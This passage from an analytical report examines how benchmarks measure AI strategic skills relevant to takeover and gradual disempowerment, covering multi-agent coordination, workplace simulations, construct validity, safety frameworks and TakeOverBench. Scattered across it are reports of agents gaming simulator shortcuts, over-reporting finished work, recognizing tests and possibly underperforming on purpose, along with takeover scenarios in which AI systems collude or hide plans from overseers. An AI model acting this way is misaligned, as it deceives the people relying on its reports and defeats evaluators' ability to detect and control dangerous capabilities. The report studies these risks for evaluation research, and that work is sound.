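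More communication could be harmful. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams had to find urgent patients an appointment in time and rebook any patients this displaced. They succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and about 70% with them. Clear procedures, such as finishing the booking before ending the call, raised the success rate with direct messages to 95%. The coordinator succeeded in 84% of cases without those procedures.

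A coordinator has the advantage of seeing every request. The bicycle maker's departments could share a coordinator, but the bicycle maker and its rival would never agree to share one.

### A workday in a simulated company

For now, an agent is more likely to join a human organization than to replace one. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests how well an agent works among colleagues by simulating a nine-hour workday at each of 56 companies. Each company has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook, which contains 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine requests and runs a project across several departments. Only its colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so the agent has to get their help in time. New events during the day can force it to change its priorities.

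A program checks the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything forbidden. The agent passes a workday only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of 18 models, passing 69.6% of the 56 workdays. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, and 13 models passed fewer than 20%.

Under this all-or-nothing rule, an agent with 20 responsibilities a day and an independent 98% chance of meeting each one would pass only 67% of days. A failed day may contain a lot of good work, but an organization that leaves an agent unsupervised needs the reliability this rule measures.

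Agents did much worse at delivering complete software projects. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave each agent 26 simulated colleagues, who held different parts of the requirements. The two leading models' software passed about 63% of its tests, but the models completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague first but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. In a team of agents, other members might build on that unfinished work.

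Neither benchmark shows how agents would cope with real colleagues. *CoworkerBench* (2026) points out that ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts. Scripts make the test easier to repeat, but real colleagues may forget a request, resent it or offer help the agent did not know to ask for.

### Comparisons with human organizations

No published study appears to have given the same job to a group of agents and a human organization. Most studies of agent teams compare them with a single agent. The forecasting contest between ten bots and ten professionals comes closest, but those bots never worked together. In CEO Arena, each competing firm had only one AI manager.

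*MiniCorp* (2026) compares a simulated firm with evidence from real ones. This tests how realistic the firm is, but not how well it is run. GPT-5.6 Sol agents read company data each week, message one another and make proposals to a chief executive. The simulated customers respond to price changes about as strongly as customers in published studies do. The paper also examines whether the agents' work comes from colleagues' requests, as it often does in a real company, or from their own plans.

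Comparing the agents directly with a human team would require a rule for what counts as equal resources. Suppose a team of ten consultants takes a month to plan the bicycle maker's market entry and charges $100,000. Researchers could give the agents the same time, the same money or the same number of workers. Ten agents might cost very little, while $100,000 could pay for thousands. The bicycle maker would want to know which group gives better advice for the money. Researchers studying disempowerment would care more about how well the agents could do if their owner ran as many copies as it could afford.

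## How well current tests cover the skills that matter

Researchers have tested AI systems against strong human competitors in forecasting, bargaining and persuasion. They know much less about the skills an AI takeover would depend on most, such as coordinating many workers and hiding plans, and hardly any tests of those skills include people.

### Construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. For an agent that ends CEO-Bench with $12 million in the simulation, construct validity is the degree to which that result is evidence that the agent could run a real software company.

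*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence that can support such a claim. One is content validity, which a test has if it covers the whole skill, including the parts that are hard to score. Most strategy tests are weak on this because they cover only one or two of the six kinds of work in the bicycle maker's decision.

A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure of the same skill. RehearsalBench has the best evidence of criterion validity, since it ranked models in almost the same order as a test on 33 real organizational changes did. Vending-Bench has less evidence, because models from families that profit on the benchmark have lost money in real businesses.

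A test's scores should also agree more closely with other tests of the same skill than with tests of different skills. Of the two models that appear in both RehearsalBench and CEO Arena, GPT-6 Astra came first in both and Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly in both. This could be because both tests measure management skill, or because both measure general ability. To find out which, researchers would need to check whether strategy tests agree more closely with one another than with tests of mathematics or coding.

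Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers presented evidence for construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review ends in 2024, before researchers built most of the tests of strategy. Some newer tests are better. FutureEval, for example, publishes a range for every comparison between bots and professionals.

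Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring the parts of a complex skill separately. CEO-Bench's final cash figure combines pricing, negotiation, planning and the ability to search a database by writing code. A good manager who writes bad code would fail, and readers could not tell why from the score.

### The best test for each skill

The table below lists the skills that the disempowerment scenarios require, with the strongest test of each described so far. Bargaining, persuasion and alliances have separate rows because researchers test them separately.

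| Skill | Best existing test | Human baseline | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | FutureEval | Ten professional forecasters | Questions that take years to resolve |
| Predicting the effects of its own choices | RehearsalBench | None (the best of 540 computer-generated plans) | Rivals who respond |
| Anticipating opponents | Colonel Blotto tournament | 207 human plans | Any chance to learn about an opponent and adapt |
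| Bargaining | PieArena | Students finishing a negotiation course | Later dealings with the same partner |
| Persuasion | Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Professional canvassers and elite debaters | Persuading anyone to take a serious risk |
| Building alliances | Cicero's Diplomacy league | 82 online players | Current models |
| Allocating resources over time | CEO Arena | None (a fixed-rule program) | Finding out whether a market exists |
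| Coordinating many workers | Comparison by Kim and colleagues | None (a single agent) | Groups of more than nine agents |
| Hiding plans from overseers | Payne's nuclear crisis game | None | Overseers who can inspect a player's records |
| Judging whether an attempt can succeed | Simulated worlds of Lee and colleagues | None (a simple statistical rule) | The forecaster's own plans |

Human baselines are missing for most of the skills that matter most. Four of the five skills that a takeover by a misaligned AI would require have no human baseline in the table. The fifth, anticipating opponents, has one, but it comes from a game in which each player makes a single decision. Forecasting, bargaining and persuasion have excellent human baselines, but they would only be helpful in a takeover, not required.

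This is mostly because a person can give a forecast or hold a conversation in minutes, while a single run of a simulated company could take an executive two weeks.

The last two tests in the table only approximate the skill they are listed for. Payne could measure how far a model's actions departed from its public signals, but deceiving a rival government is different from deceiving a developer who can read the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues can measure overconfidence exactly, but only in models' forecasts of what other players will do. Neither test compares a model's estimate of its own chances of success with its actual results.

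Gradual disempowerment depends on whether organizations give decisions to AI and can take them back. These tests don't measure that, so a survey of which decisions firms have delegated would be more useful than a higher score on any of them.

### Faults that recur across tests

Several common faults in tests can make a model look more capable than it is. In CEO-Bench, for example, the competitor follows fixed formulas, so an agent that finds a weakness can exploit it for 500 days, whereas a human rival would eventually notice.

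Most test designers also give the model its goal. NovaMind's agents were told from the first day that only cash counted, while real managers have to decide what their firm is for. Forecasting tests have a similar gap. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that no benchmark measures deciding which questions to ask. In the company's own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous rules for settling the answer. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells this kind of work, but a firm that asks about diesel bans when its real problem is a shortage of mechanics will gain little from an accurate answer.

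Simulators often have rules that a model can exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol let its last customers leave in CEO-Bench, which carried no penalty because the simulation ended on a known day. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks. One agent, asked to design an efficient sorting method, submitted a published solution and got full marks, although its record contained no search for a method of its own. The agent broke no rule, but the score does not measure its ability to discover anything.

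Shao and colleagues measure the damage with a simple difference:

score inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it.

Where this comparison was possible, inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Shortcuts appeared in about two thirds of the records from one science benchmark and two thirds of the tasks in a research benchmark, but the rate in business simulations could be quite different. Rerunning CEO-Bench with a secret final day could show how much its fixed ending matters.

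Too few runs can make a model look better or worse than it is. CEO-Bench uses three runs per model, so a model that goes bankrupt half the time has a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three.

Other faults tend to make models look less capable than they are. Results depend on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for example, made less money on CEO-Bench inside coding tools than in a simpler setup. Researchers can also mistake how a model tends to act for what it is able to do. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's nuclear crisis games probably came more from restraint than from lack of skill.

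A model may also recognize that it is in a test, as Claude Fable did in a Vending-Bench run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model could perform badly on purpose to appear harmless, and a low score alone would not reveal that the failure was deliberate.

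A score can therefore overstate or understate a system's ability, and which error is worse depends on the decision. A firm about to let an agent set its prices should worry most about inflated scores, while a government that wants to know whether a system could outplan it should worry more about ability that the score doesn't show.

### People with AI as the opponent

Most human baselines consist of people working without AI. They show whether AI can do a job that people now do, but they are a poor guide to how AI would fare in a struggle for power, because governments and firms will have AI systems too. The gap that matters then is between AI working alone and people working with AI. If people with AI do at least as well as AI alone, institutions with equal access to AI can keep up.

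Two studies from 2026 measured parts of this gap in forecasting. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 26 teams of three, made up of students and other adults in Berkeley, California, forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four models, the best of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Team members discussed the questions, but each gave a separate forecast. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

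| Forecaster | Number of people | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The 42 people with access to AI averaged about 13.5, slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the AI alone. Even those who mostly adopted the AI's answer were much less accurate than the AI.

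The nine most successful people scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. But Ming sorted people by working style after seeing how they had worked, so the study can't show that the style caused the accuracy. These nine might have been good forecasters even without AI. Their lead over the average AI was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the two best models were closer to them, at 4.6.

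In the other study, *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) show that a weak forecaster can improve a strong one's forecasts. They use "relative competence" to mean the value of a model's forecast to someone who already has another forecast. Suppose the bicycle maker's managers give each of two cities a 60% chance of banning diesel vans, while a model gives the first city 20% and the second 0%. The first city bans the vans and the second doesn't.

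| Forecast | First city (ban) | Second city (no ban) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 60% | 60% | 0.26 |
| Model | 20% | 0% | 0.32 |
| Average of the two | 40% | 30% | 0.225 |

The model's forecasts were less accurate than the managers', but they correctly identified which city was more likely to act, while the managers' forecasts did not. Averaging the two sets of forecasts keeps this information and cancels part of the model's pessimistic bias.

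Tiwari and colleagues combined forecasts from four fairly weak models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical methods on 4,974 past questions. The best model alone had 25% more error than the existing forecasts, but the combined forecasts had 3.35% less error than the existing ones (95% range 1.8% to 4.9%). The models helped least on questions where many people had already taken part, and their benefit on Polymarket was too small to distinguish from zero. On 1,173 later questions, the overall gain was similar but not statistically significant.

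The models' contribution roughly halved when they saw the existing forecast before giving their own. If people behave similarly, managers should write down their forecasts before seeing the AI's, then combine the two using a formula based on past accuracy. People who know less than an AI overall could then still improve its forecasts with information it lacks. For example, the bicycle maker's sales staff may have heard that a large courier is unhappy with the rival. Tiwari and colleagues added AI to existing forecasts, so they did not test whether people can improve an AI's forecasts.

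Strategies are harder to combine than forecasts. A firm can average forecasts of 40% and 60%, but someone has to choose between a plan to build depots and a plan to cut prices. In the group bargaining experiment described earlier, people often changed or ignored good proposals from an AI adviser. Many institutions with access to AI may therefore still perform much worse than an AI that acts alone.

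The institution's AI adviser could also be a copy of the system the institution is trying to contain. A realistic test would give some teams an AI adviser that secretly works for the other side, and others a weaker adviser they can trust.

### What safety frameworks test

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists thresholds in Anthropic's policy for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated AI research, but none for strategy or planning. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describe changes to the research and weapons thresholds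 but no new threshold for strategy.

Some of these thresholds cover strategy indirectly. Serious sabotage would require a system to choose a worthwhile target and avoid detection. The research threshold concerns whether AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, so it includes any planning skill that contributes. But even research ability, which companies test heavily, is hard to judge. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

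Other companies' frameworks have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking. A company could follow such a framework exactly and still miss a sudden improvement in strategic skill. However, these scores cover written commitments, and a company may test more than it promises to.

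Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. The code lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategizing among the capabilities that could create this risk. But it lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, and no widely accepted test could show when a model's strategic skill had raised the risk to that level.

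*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should show how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. To do this, a test must explicitly link its scores to a scenario.

### Linking benchmarks to takeover scenarios

TakeOverBench is the most direct attempt to make this link. Two campaign organizations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched the website in January 2026. They chose public benchmarks to represent the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, and connected those capabilities to four takeover scenarios. In one scenario, AI systems in powerful positions collude to take control, which according to the site would require long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.

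TakeOverBench's coverage is weakest for political strategy, which it measures with ForecastBench. Its *Political strategy* acknowledges that this benchmark does not directly measure the skill, but considers it the best available option. Predicting who will win an election is very different from winning one. The score also depends on human help, as OpenAI's o3 scored 20% when its prompt included a human crowd's forecast and 8% when it didn't.

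GPT-5 has the top score on the site, 23%, on a scale where 100% represents the best forecaster in the data. AI systems have since roughly matched the superforecasters. An updated version of this scale would therefore put AI close to 100% on political strategy, without anyone having tested whether it could win over politicians.

Planning has a better test, METR's time horizon, but the scale TakeOverBench.com uses for it is arbitrary. The site first set 100% at tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. In the comments on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, one commenter wrote that METR did not consider 8 hours enough for a takeover and used 40 hours as a working lower bound. The commenter called 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold, and the site adopted it a week after the launch. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 12% on the new scale and would have scored 60% on the old one.

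The 27-hour horizon METR reported in November 2026 would correspond to about 68%, though METR measured it on different tasks. At the current rate of growth, public models will reach 100% around January 2027, but that would not show that a takeover had become possible.

Other scores were between 4 and 13 months old by spring 2026, according to TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*. The site has no benchmark for deception, even though deception is among the nine capabilities it started from. Its makers acknowledge many of the gaps, including that nobody knows exactly where the dangerous levels lie and that researchers often fail to run existing benchmarks on new models. Still, unlike most company frameworks, the site puts each scenario next to the evidence for it, so readers can see which evidence is weak.

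### A better test

A better test would make whole organizations compete for something real, within limits that keep any damage small. Researchers could, for example, set up three small firms that sell and repair used bicycles in each of 20 towns. Five people without AI would manage one firm, five people with AI would manage another, and AI agents would manage the third. Each firm would start with the same amount of money and have one hired worker for the physical jobs. The trial would last about 12 weeks.

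The human managers would work as a team, with telephones and a division of labor. The three firms in each town would see one another's prices and remember what their rivals did, so a tactic that worked early might fail later. The customers would be real people, free to buy from none of the firms. The researchers would own the firms, cap their spending and veto illegal orders. They would also record each veto, because an agent that needs many vetoes is not managing the firm on its own.

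Before the test starts, researchers would publish the scoring rules, the smallest difference between firms that would matter, and the claim that each possible result would support. Each firm's score would be its value on a secret final day, as judged by an independent appraiser, so a manager would gain nothing by abandoning customers near the end. Half of the AI-run firms would use one scaffold and half another, to show how much the scaffold affects the results.

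Each week, managers would also forecast their rivals' next prices, their own sales with and without any change they were considering, and the chance that their current plan would meet its target. Comparing the forecasts of meeting the target with the results would show how well a model judges its own chances. Researchers could check the sales forecasts for options a firm did not choose by rerunning a simulated copy of the town, as Lee and colleagues do with their simulated worlds.

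Published studies give no price for a test like this, but a rough estimate is possible:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human managers | 200 people, 10 hours a week at $60 an hour | $1.44 million |
| Shop workers | 60 people, 40 hours a week at $25 an hour | $0.72 million |
| Starting money | 60 firms with $10,000 each | $0.60 million |
| Computing | 40 firms with $5,000 each | $0.20 million |
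| Researchers, legal advice and oversight | Lump sum | $0.54 million |
| Total | | $3.50 million |

Using full-time managers would raise the total to about $7.8 million, and experienced executives would cost more, though sales would offset some of the expense. That is a lot for one benchmark but little for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI.

Twenty towns would be enough to detect a large difference between two kinds of firm, meaning an average gap of roughly two thirds of the gap's typical variation from town to town. A smaller gap could easily be missed. A bicycle shop is also much simpler than a ministry or an army staff.

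### The case against building it

The strongest objection to building a good test of strategy is that developers could also use it to train AI systems in strategy. A realistic test with a clear score would let them reward strategic success during training, which they have mostly had no way to do. The test's records would also show in detail how skilled human managers respond to an AI rival.

The real trial would be of little use for training models, because 20 towns produce only 20 results per type of firm every 12 weeks. The simulated copy is more dangerous because a developer could run it millions of times. Researchers could withhold the simulator and the managers' records from developers and let outside evaluators run models on them.

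Companies already want agents that can run businesses, so a bicycle-shop trial would probably add little to their efforts. The argument against testing is much stronger for a realistic test of planning a coup or deceiving overseers, skills with less commercial demand. A benchmark that rewarded models for finding legal weak points in a constitution, one of the uses Forethought warns about, would also be material for training models to find them. It is safer to test harmless parts of these skills separately, such as whether a model can predict how a committee will vote in a fictional country.

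The test would also be slow. If preparing it, running it and analyzing the results took six months, time horizons would roughly triple in that period at the current rate. A reassuring result could therefore be out of date when published, and a company might still cite it when releasing a newer model. Limits on an agent's money, access and permissions do not go out of date in this way.

These are good reasons to restrict the test and to keep such limits in place whatever the results, but weaker reasons not to run it. Companies and governments will hand strategic decisions to AI anyway, and without the test they would have to rely on forecasting scores and simulated profits.
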